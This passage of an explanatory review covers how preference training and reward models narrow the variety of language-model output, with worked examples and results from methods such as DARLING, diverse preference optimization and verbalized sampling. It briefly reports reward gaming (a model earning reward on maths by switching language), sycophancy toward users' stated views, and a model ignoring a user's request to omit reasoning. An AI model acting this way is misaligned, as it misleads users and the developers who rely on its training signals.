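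P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

Equal scores mean that each response wins half the time. A lead of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the quantity that training minimizes. It is the sum, over all recorded choices, of

log(1 + e^−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))

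The training loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, so training pushes the scores toward the order that raters chose. When raters choose between the same two responses many times, the best-fitting score difference is the logarithm of the ratio of one response's wins to its losses.

### Two kinds of user, one score

Suppose many people type the same request for a poem, and each chooses between an original poem and a standard one. Suppose also that 40% of them want the original poem and the rest want the standard one.

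| Users | Share | Choose the original poem | Reward difference that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want something new | 40% | 90% | +2.2 |
| Want the standard thing | 60% | 20% | −1.4 |
| Everyone together | 100% | 48% | −0.08 |

The 48% is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, and the logarithm of 0.48 / 0.52 is about −0.08. A reward model trained only on the request and the choices will therefore give the two poems nearly equal scores, although each group of users clearly prefers one of them.

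Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In the example, the average of the two groups' differences is 0.4 × 2.2 − 0.6 × 1.4, or about +0.05, which slightly favors the original poem. The fitted difference favors the standard one, because a user who can't stand stock poems gets the same single vote as a user who mildly prefers them.

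Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small difference in score. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalizes drift from the starting model, with weight β on the penalty. At the optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. If β is 0.05, a score difference of −0.08 multiplies the original poem's relative probability by e^−1.6, or about 0.2. A model that used to write the two poems equally often would write the original one about 17% of the time, whichever kind of user was asking.

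The reward model receives the request as input, so it can learn from a cue in the wording, such as a mention of an office card. Information about what each user expected is missing only when users type the same words but want different things, which usually happens when an expectation is unstated.

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict, which loses more information about how closely people were divided. Halpern and colleagues say this practice is common. If a narrow majority of people preferred the standard poem, the original poem would still win 47% of the verdicts with three judges per pair, but only about 10% with a thousand, because larger panels more reliably reflect the overall majority.

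Halpern and colleagues also describe a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it favors bland options over distinctive ones. For example, judges might rank five poems, one of them striking and another pleasant. If 45% of judges rank the striking poem first and 55% rank it last, it beats a random rival 45% of the time. If every judge ranks the pleasant poem second, it beats three of its four rivals, or 75%, so it gets the higher reward even though no judge ranks it first.

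Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tried this on preference data from Anthropic, in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, and used the ranges to detect where the two aims conflicted. For the kitchen poem, a wide range could indicate that users disagree about fresh imagery. That would be a reason for an assistant to offer both versions, but the range wouldn't show which one this user wants.

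### Typicality bias

Raters may also favor familiar text regardless of what the user wanted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench, call this typicality bias. They expected it from psychology, where experiments have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read text as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

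r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to the response before post-training, and ε(x) is noise. The weight α is positive if raters favor predictable text.

The effect on the trained model follows in three steps:

1. At the optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), as above.
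2. Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into π_ref(y | x)^(α/β). The noise is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels.
3. The new probability is therefore proportional to π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good responses, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y | x)^γ. Suppose the untuned model compares time to a river in 60% of its metaphors, to a weaver in 30% and to a glacier in 10%, and all three are equally good. If γ is 3, training changes these shares to about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. More data or a better reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the reward model would be reproducing the raters' choices correctly.

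Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using one untuned model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another. When a response was one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, so it got the higher rating about 59% of the time. That corresponds to a reward difference of at least 0.35, more than four times the size of the −0.08 in the poem example.

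They also checked four other preference datasets with five untuned models. The preferred response was the more predictable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This check didn't control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 rather than people judged the responses.

There is good evidence that raters choose predictable text more often, but weaker evidence that this is a bias. A rater may choose the clearer of two correct answers, and that answer may also be the more predictable one. Many requests also call for a standard answer, and a rater who prefers the usual definition of "escrow" is right to do so. A single α for all requests combines that sensible preference with a taste for clichés in poems. Estimating α separately for requests that call for something new and requests that don't would help to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues' estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for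 γ, because they are based on predictability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

Models can also lose variety before they are trained on preference data. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at each stage of its training. Diversity fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after training on example conversations, and then to 10.8% after preference training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also attributes sameness to training on instructions. On requests where every option should be equally likely, the tested models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can leave a model either less or more varied than the text it should match,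 depending on the model and the data.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several responses, such as five, and the probability of each. They reason that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, but when the request is for a distribution of jokes, the most typical answer is a varied list.

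When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song. People also rated the diversity of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, verbalized sampling scored 3.01, and asking for a list without probabilities scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little. They made more difference for poems, where direct requests scored 1.90, verbalized sampling 2.39, and lists 2.07.

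These results suggest that preference training makes unusual answers rarer without removing them from the model. An assistant that has inferred that a user wants an original answer can still produce one, but verbalized sampling doesn't help it make that inference.

### What raters recognize and what they like

A memorized passage is highly predictable to the model that memorized it, so typicality bias would tend to favor copied text too, though there is little direct evidence of this. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that a novice judge might give a poem high marks without knowing that the model had copied it from its training data. They argue partly on this basis for scoring originality separately from quality, but they don't present it as an experimental result. Such a judge wouldn't necessarily prefer copied text. They might have judged a good line on its merits, and would have chosen differently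 if they had known its source.

Expert and lay readers can prefer different writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers trained in master's programs compete against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Judges didn't know who had written what. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, while the 131 lay judges preferred the models' writing. After the researchers trained models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time.

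If such judgments were pooled, they would mostly reflect the general readers' taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which reports an experiment with the same two conditions, three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. The researchers analyzed the groups separately, but in a combined majority vote, the general readers would have outvoted the trained writers whenever the general readers agreed with one another.

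Earlier studies show a similar split. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which average readers found AI writing better than human writing, and two in which literary experts found it worse. The experts were comparing AI with professional writers, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because one group of average readers preferred AI even to canonical poets such as Shakespeare.

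Lay readers don't seem to dislike novelty itself. Saakyan and colleagues found that a model's novelty scores predicted experts' choices and helped to predict a crowd's. The model's scores for how well phrases fit their context predicted only the crowd's choices, perhaps because the two groups disagree about which odd phrases work.

Hiring experts as raters would change the taste that the data records and might improve a model's poems, but the data still wouldn't record what the person requesting a poem wanted. An expert could easily pick the most striking verse for an office card whose signers wanted the usual one.

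### The Artificial Hivemind

If raters everywhere favor predictable text and companies train their models on much the same writing, the models should converge on the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) found strong signs of such convergence but does not establish its causes.

Infinity-Chat is a dataset of 26,070 real user requests that allow many good answers. GPT-4o identified them among 37,426 requests that users had sent to GPT-4. About 58% ask for creative content and 15% for brainstorming, and some requests fall under more than one type. A request can allow many answers without the user wanting an unusual one, and Infinity-Chat doesn't label whether the user wanted one.

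The researchers then gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used an embedding to measure how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

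Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

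Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, where they describe a large cluster of answers about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The second cluster was therefore mostly an artifact of the plot, but this doesn't suggest the models are more inventive, since most answers still used a river.

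Schaeffer and colleagues' other objections are more serious. The topic of time was among the least varied of the 12 they tried. They also compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still exceeded 0.8 in similarity. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more repetitive the models are than people.

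Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, the part of their study closest to preference data. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and compared each of ten pairs, and they often disagreed. The study compared the ratings with scores from six leading reward models and other systems. The scores matched the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

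Some of this drop is arithmetic, because when answers have nearly the same average rating, there is little left to predict. The drop still matters in training, because if people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one higher, reinforcement learning will favor that one for everybody. And 25 judgments can show that people are divided over a poem, but not whether the judges have different tastes or imagined different purposes for it.

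### Votes for stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains preferences from readers looking for new fiction. They come from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The dataset has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

The researchers filtered the pairs so that the votes would better reflect the stories themselves. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the two totals had to differ clearly. The winner also had to be the story posted later, so it couldn't have won just by having more time to collect votes. Longer stories initially won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until length didn't predict the winner.

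Reward models trained on these pairs picked the winner 78% of the time on the test set, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they noticed that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor. So the votes probably carry some information about originality, at least relative to what these readers had seen before.

Votes in LitBench also reflect jokes, emotion and social habits, and the dataset has no separate label for originality. In one test, GPT models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and people compared the stories that a LitBench reward model ranked best and worst. They chose the best-ranked story 57% of the time and the worst-ranked one 41% of the time, which is a small gap for stories ranked first and last out of 64.

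Researchers nevertheless use LitBench to measure creativity. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (Ling, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modified Llama model beat the original 88% of the time according to a LitBench preference model. The modified model's score on the ten-noun association test rose only from 81.6 to 82.5.

LitBench's main gap for inferring an unstated expectation is that nearly everyone on the forum wants a new story. It can help teach a model what such readers enjoy, but it has no examples of people who wanted something standard, so it would not discourage a model from writing an inventive indemnity clause when the user needs a conventional one.

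### Judging one answer at a time

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern blames the sameness of model outputs partly on judging each one in isolation. If 50 raters each see one output that compares time to a river, each can reasonably give it a good mark. No rater sees all 50, so nobody penalizes the repetition. Gwern also complains that "preference learning" mostly predicts what is popular and ignores how individuals differ.

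A user who asks for a single metaphor sees only one, and may be happy with the river if they haven't met it before. A teacher who receives it from 30 students, or a user who asks every week, sees the repetition just as a rater who sees the whole set does. NoveltyBench partly addresses Gwern's complaint by giving repeated answers no credit, but its imagined user always wants something different.

### Labels that would record intent

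Teaching a model when users want originality requires intent labels, which record whether the user actually wanted something new and aren't shown to the model that answers. None of the datasets above has such labels for originality, so what follows is a set of proposals.

After users type a request but before they see any output, developers could ask some of them what they want. In the poem example, accurate labels would let a reward model recover the differences of +2.2 and −1.4. Even if a fifth of each group gave the wrong answer, the fitted differences would be about +0.9 and −0.8, which is far more informative than −0.08. But asking can create the expectation it is meant to record. Someone who hadn't thought about originality may say "something original" because it sounds better, and then prefer the familiar poem. An option such as "I don't mind" would help, as would checking the stated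 wish against the later choice.

Another approach is to place the same request in two contexts. Raters could compare the same two poems about a grandmother's kitchen, first for a contest and then for a greeting card. If they switch from the fresh poem to the familiar one, the context must be the cause, because nothing else changed. But the raters are only imagining what a contestant or a card buyer would want, and whoever writes the contexts decides how obvious the cues are. A model could score well by learning that the word "contest" means "be original", but fail with the many users who give no such hint.

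Edits and requests for another version come from users with real purposes and cost almost nothing to collect. A user who replaces "warm bread" with the smell of paraffin shows which phrase was too ordinary and what would have been better. "Give me another" is harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked the first poem or just wanted a choice. These records also leave out users who give up and those who can't see the problem, such as the doctoral student who doesn't know the research idea has already been published.

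## Training methods that make output more original in general

Developers who can't tell which users want something new can still train a model to be more original with all of them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to do this. Most change preference training to reward a good, unusual answer more than an equally good, common one.

These methods mainly increase diversity, because researchers can measure how much a model's answers differ from each other without searching its training data. A model that gives more varied answers is more likely to give a user something they haven't seen. But these methods don't check whether the model copied an unusual answer.

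### Choosing and weighting preferences

Several of the methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of answers. For each pair, it minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z). As before, β limits drift from the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

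Developers often pick the pairs by having the model write several answers, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the best with the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the loss but picked the pairs differently. They treated all answers near the top of the range of scores as good enough and chose the rarest of them, then rejected the most common of the answers near the bottom. The simplest of their three measures of rarity is how low a probability the model assigns to the answer.

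Suppose a model writes six metaphors for time, with these invented scores and probabilities.

| Metaphor | Reward score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 9.0 | 40% |
| A thief | 8.5 | 20% |
| A glacier | 8.0 | 3% |
| A teacher | 5.5 | 15% |
| Money | 3.0 | 12% |
| A spoon | 2.0 | 1% |

The usual procedure pairs the river with the spoon, which trains the model to favor its most common metaphor over one it hardly ever uses. The scores cover a range of 7 points, so a threshold of 20% admits answers within 1.4 points of the highest or lowest score. The river, the thief and the glacier fall in the high group, and money and the spoon fall in the low group. The new pair uses the rarest answer in the high group, the glacier, as the chosen answer and the more common one in the low group, money, as the rejected answer. If training doubles the glacier's probability and halves money's, the loss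 falls from 0.69 to 0.63 with a β of 0.1.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested their method on narrow creative tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for a random person, the unmodified model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. When the task was to suggest five keywords for a story, the new method produced 74.6% more distinct words than ordinary DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower.

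They also trained on 10,000 requests drawn at random from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The table compares the results on a general test of instruction following. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length. The last column counts distinct words across 32 answers to the same request.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
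| None beyond the original | 23.6% | 1,393 |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.3% | 995 |
| Rare good answers, 40% threshold | 42.3% | 1,455 |
| Rare good answers, 50% threshold | 31.3% | 1,910 |

Ordinary DPO improved the answers but made them more alike, while the new method at 40% improved them without reducing their variety. At 50%, the model could choose any answer in the top half of the range, including an odd but mediocre one. The win rate fell by 11 points, and the answers became about 80% longer, which increases the number of distinct words even if the writing is no more original.

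Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, instead changed how much each pair counts. They multiply the DPO loss for a pair by

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

All four scores describe the chosen answer and run from 0 to 1, and each score's λ sets how much it counts. Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from the other chosen answers to the same prompt. Surprise is how improbable the answer is under another model, and quality is a reward model's score. With the first three λ's at 1 and the last at 0, a chosen answer scoring 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 on the first three gets a weight of 2.1, and one scoring 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.6. The first answer's pair therefore counts 3.5 times as much in training. The weights don't change which answer is preferred, so an original answer that the raters rejected stays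 rejected.

The novelty score measures how far apart in meaning the words within an answer are, then takes the absolute difference between that distance and the average for the other chosen answers. If the average is 0.6, answers at 0.8 and 0.4 both score 0.2 before scaling. An answer full of near-synonyms can therefore get the same novelty score as one that connects distant ideas.

Ismayilzada and colleagues collected more than 200,000 responses that people had given on over 30 psychological tests of creativity, each rated by at least two human judges. From the English responses they made 42,058 preference pairs, choosing the response with the higher creativity rating in each. After training on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored higher than GPT-4o on novelty, diversity and surprise. The training weights were based on these same measures, so the gains are unsurprising.

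In a blind comparison, people also preferred the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to every model they compared it with, including GPT-4o. That is better evidence, but there isn't much of it. The 320 comparisons covered 20 pairings of models, about 16 per pairing, and all came from four sentence-completion prompts. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse, perhaps because reward models give typical text higher scores.

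### Rewarding quality and variety together

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds diversity to the reward used in reinforcement learning. Its method, DARLING, modifies an algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each request. The algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity, the share of the other answers in the group that a classifier judges meaningfully different from it. The classifier was trained on human labels from NoveltyBench.

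Suppose the group contains two river metaphors with quality scores of 0.9 each, a glacier metaphor with 0.8 and a spoon metaphor with 0.3. If the reward is quality alone, the average is 0.725, so each river is 0.175 above it and the glacier only 0.075. Under DARLING, each river differs from two of the three other answers, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The glacier and the spoon differ from all the others and keep their 0.8 and 0.3. The average is now 0.575, which puts the glacier 0.225 above it and each river only 0.025. The spoon is still well below average, because being unique can't raise an answer's reward above its quality score.

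Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 random WildChat requests, with eight answers in each group. The table shows how many of ten answers were distinct on NoveltyBench, and the win rate on the same kind of general test that Lanchantin and colleagues used, but with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model and training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
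| Llama 3.1 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The DARLING models produced more varied output than the original models and outperformed the models trained for quality alone. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training and so find better answers. Compared with similarly rated models on a creative writing test, the smaller model did best at being interesting and original and at avoiding clichés.

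The method depends on a good measure of how much answers differ. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences found in no other answer, the model's NoveltyBench score fell to 3.59. On mathematics problems, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

### Borrowing from a model without post-training

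A base model, meaning one without post-training, usually produces more varied output than a post-trained model but is worse at following instructions. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained one model to produce varied output and follow instructions well. They generated the training text by running a base model and its post-trained version together, switching between them token by token. The base model chose the next token when many continuations were plausible, and the post-trained model chose it when one was clearly likely or when it was punctuation. They then placed markers around the stretches that came from the base model.

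They did this for 4,000 writing requests, with three outputs each, and trained the post-trained model on the resulting 12,000 texts. The finished model inserts the markers itself as it writes, so it no longer needs the base model. Leaving the markers out of the training text generally made the writing worse.

The original Llama 3.1 8B began three stories about the only person who remembers yesterday with "I woke up to an eerie silence". The retrained version opened with a walk down a street, a crowd whispering, and a narrator who doesn't know what is happening. Across all the stories written to the same prompt, 37% of the retrained model's names for people and places were unique, compared with 18% of the original's. Student annotators compared sets of five stories on 50 topics and judged the retrained model's set more creative 70.3% of the time. They agreed so little about quality that Sahu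 and colleagues scored it automatically instead.

Those scores are mixed. A reward model trained on writers' preferences scored four of the five retrained models higher than the originals, but GPT-5 mini rated all five less coherent and less relevant to the request. For Llama, relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. Stories that stray from the prompt may not be what the user asked for, even if they read well.

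This model learns only where in a text to be less conventional. Every training request was a writing task, and the markers recorded where the base model had been free to vary, not whether the user wanted variation. The experiments don't show how often the model would insert the markers while drafting a lease.

### Unlearning flattery

Ling and colleagues trained models to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to repeat the opinion a user has expressed. LitBench's preference model heavily favored their stories, even though the training didn't target creativity. They added an instruction such as "You are a sycophantic assistant" to 400 prompts and collected the flattering answers. Then they removed the instruction and trained the model to make those answers less likely. They gave the first 15 tokens of each answer little weight, because otherwise the model could satisfy the training by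 dropping openers like "You are absolutely right!" and still flatter the user.

On questions where the user had stated a view, Llama 3 8B's rate of agreement fell by an average of 41 percentage points, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 13. Qwen's stories beat the original model's 70% of the time on LitBench. Scores on a separate creative writing test rose slightly, from 40.2 to 42.0 for Llama and from 31.1 to 34.2 for Qwen.

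Ling and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and creativity across 30 saved versions of Llama, but both could change as training goes on without either causing the other. Their control experiments are more informative. Training Llama to unlearn things other than sycophancy mostly made its stories worse. In one control, its score on the ten-noun association test rose to 87.2, but its stories beat the original model's only 4.5% of the time. So unlearning in general doesn't explain why the stories improved when Llama was trained to be less sycophantic, though Ling and colleagues say they haven't established that lower sycophancy was the cause.

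### Varying the instructions instead of the model

Some of the same gains are possible without any training. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) searched for a set of ten system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. A language model proposes candidates, and the search discards any that lead to poor answers. It then compares each remaining candidate with the prompt that produces the most similar answers, among the default and those already in the set, and adds the candidate for which the difference is largest. For each user request, the system picks one of the ten prompts at random.

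Chen and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on four sets of tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Asking for several answers with probabilities | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Ten system prompts without the search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten system prompts from the search | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

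Novelty rose from 1.00 to 3.34, but it was measured against the same model's answers under the default instruction. Those default answers could hardly score above the bottom of the scale, and the higher score shows only that the new answers differ from the model's usual ones, not from anything people have written. No people judged the answers. Ten prompts that a model wrote in one go, without any search, gave about two-thirds of the gain in diversity and almost nine-tenths of the gain in novelty. The search added the rest but reduced quality somewhat further.

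The search has practical advantages. Prompts found with a model of 1.7 billion parameters also worked on one with 32 billion, where diversity rose by 1.28 and quality fell by only 0.11. Developers can also turn a system prompt off, whereas changing the model's parameters affects every conversation. An assistant could use the ten prompts for a poem and the default for a contract, but it would first have to recognize which kind of request it had received.

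### What happens when the user wants the standard thing

None of these methods teaches a model to recognize when a request calls for originality without saying so. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on tests of creativity and Sahu and colleagues on writing requests, so their training data included few cases where originality would be a mistake. Lanchantin and colleagues and Li and colleagues used random requests in their general training, but rewarded rare or different answers to every one of those requests.

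Training on random requests could still teach a model part of the distinction by accident. If all of its answers to a factual question agree, DARLING gives each of them a diversity of 0 and therefore the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. But the model would be learning where it can vary its answers without losing reward, which isn't the same as where the user wants variety. For example, a reward model may give high scores to 20 different wordings of an indemnity clause, even when the user wants the standard one.

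Rewarding variety can also reinforce errors. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital four times and answers Canberra three times and Sydney once. The reward model scores Canberra 0.9 and, being imperfect, Sydney 0.4. Each Canberra answer differs from one of the three other answers, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3. The Sydney answer differs from all three, so its reward stays at 0.4, and training makes the wrong answer more likely.

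A strict check on correctness prevents this. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a wrong answer had a quality of 0, so it earned no reward however diverse it was. DARLING raised the share of problems solved on the first try in these experiments by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most factual questions in ordinary conversation have no such check.

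Results on the other tests of accuracy are mixed. Ling and colleagues' Llama scored about the same as before on a broad exam of factual knowledge and slightly better on school mathematics. Sahu and colleagues found that their version of Qwen3 8B learned more from later training in mathematics than the original did, scoring 47.8% on competition problems it hadn't trained on, compared with the original's 43.8%.

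Training that makes a model more creative may also weaken its reasoning. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that must connect several words on a board without suggesting the others. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but its accuracy fell by two points on graduate-level science questions and from 80% to 67% on a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so the second drop amounts to four problems. The two smaller models mostly improved at reasoning, but their creativity improved less consistently. Deshpande and colleagues advise against using their models for medical advice, legal reasoning or scientific fact-checking.

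As another side effect, Ismayilzada and colleagues' models produced more unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. This may be partly because their data includes tests of malevolent creativity, where an inventive way of hurting someone can earn a high rating.

All of these accuracy tests use questions with a definite answer. None of the experiments gives separate results for editing, where a user wants a text translated or corrected but otherwise unchanged. The nearest evidence is a test of following explicit instructions such as word limits, on which Ling and colleagues' Llama model fell from 52.4 to 50.0 and their Qwen model rose from 80.5 to 82.5.

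One of Li and colleagues' examples suggests how this training could go wrong. A user shopping for a leather wallet asks for the first website to check, wants just one suggestion, and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B replied "Amazon" all four times. The version trained with DARLING named Fossil, Bellroy and Coach, which may well be better suggestions, but it justified each one with a paragraph on warranties, card slots or tanning methods. Two of its answers named Bellroy and differed mainly in their reasons, which the user had asked not to hear.

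### Whether to raise originality for everyone

Despite these side effects, there is a serious argument for making an assistant more original whatever each user expects. Users, like raters, mostly see one answer at a time. A teacher who gets a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elara can't know that 400 other teachers got the same character, so only the developer can correct the repetition.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser showed this loss of collective variety in a 2024 experiment with very short stories. Writers who could take ideas from GPT-4 produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but that resembled one another more than stories written without help. GPT-4 is now old, but later work suggests that switching to a different assistant wouldn't help much. Jiang and colleagues found similar answers across more than 70 models, and Sahu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emily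 Wenger and Yoed Kenett that also found similarity across model families.

Diversity is the right thing to train for this purpose, though it is only a rough substitute for originality when one person wants a new poem. The 400 teachers as a group don't need a subject that no one has written about before, as long as they don't all get a beekeeper.

Supporters can add that it is hard to recognize which requests call for originality. The small open-weight models in Jain and colleagues' tests misjudged the type of task about half the time, which makes a method that doesn't need this judgment attractive. And if DARLING's higher win rates reflect what users want, most people would lose nothing from such a method.

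However, those win rates come from another model's judgment of single answers, and an overall average can hide a loss on the minority of requests where invention does harm. The argument from collective variety also applies only where variety benefits the group. Lawyers reuse a standard indemnity clause partly because courts have already interpreted it. If an assistant gave 400 companies 400 different clauses, the companies and the people they sign contracts with would lose the protection of that settled interpretation. People also benefit from getting the same medical terms, safety warnings and citation formats as everyone else.

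Suppose 20% of requests call for something new, and general training raises the chance of an original answer by 30 percentage points on every request. Out of 100 requests, six more users get originality they wanted, and 24 more get originality they didn't want. The training is worthwhile only if failing to give a wanted original answer does more than four times as much harm as giving an unwanted one. Unoriginal answers also reduce collective variety, which could push the harm above that threshold for stories, but is unlikely to do so for an assistant that also drafts contracts and answers medical questions.

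Whether the same training is worthwhile depends on the product. In an app for novelists, perhaps 90% of requests call for something new. The training would then be worthwhile unless unwanted originality did more than nine times as much harm as a missed expectation, and a novelist can easily delete a synonym that is too strange.

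## Training a model to tell when originality is wanted

A developer could avoid much of this trade-off by rewarding originality only on requests that call for it. Jain and colleagues tried something close to this in a preliminary experiment. They made two changes to DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity. First, they replaced the original classifier with GPT-4o, which judged whether two answers differed using a definition of difference for that type of task. Two solutions to a mathematics problem, for example, counted as different only if they used different methods. Second, for questions with one correct answer, they multiplied quality by 1 minus diversity, so that agreeing with the other answers would raise an answer's reward.

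They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 steps on 10,000 random WildChat requests, with eight answers to each. The table shows how many of five answers were meaningfully different at a temperature of 1.0.

| Training | One correct answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 1.45 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| Quality only | 4.00 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
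| DARLING with task-specific judging | 3.89 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

The new reward made creative writing and advice much more varied, but it barely reduced variety on questions with one correct answer, where variety is a fault. The trained model gave almost four different answers to such questions. Training for quality alone had the same effect, and the difference between 4.00 and 3.89 is within the margin of error. The new reward helped more at a temperature of 0.1, where the model gave 2.58 different answers compared with 3.47 for DARLING, but the original model gave only 1.08.

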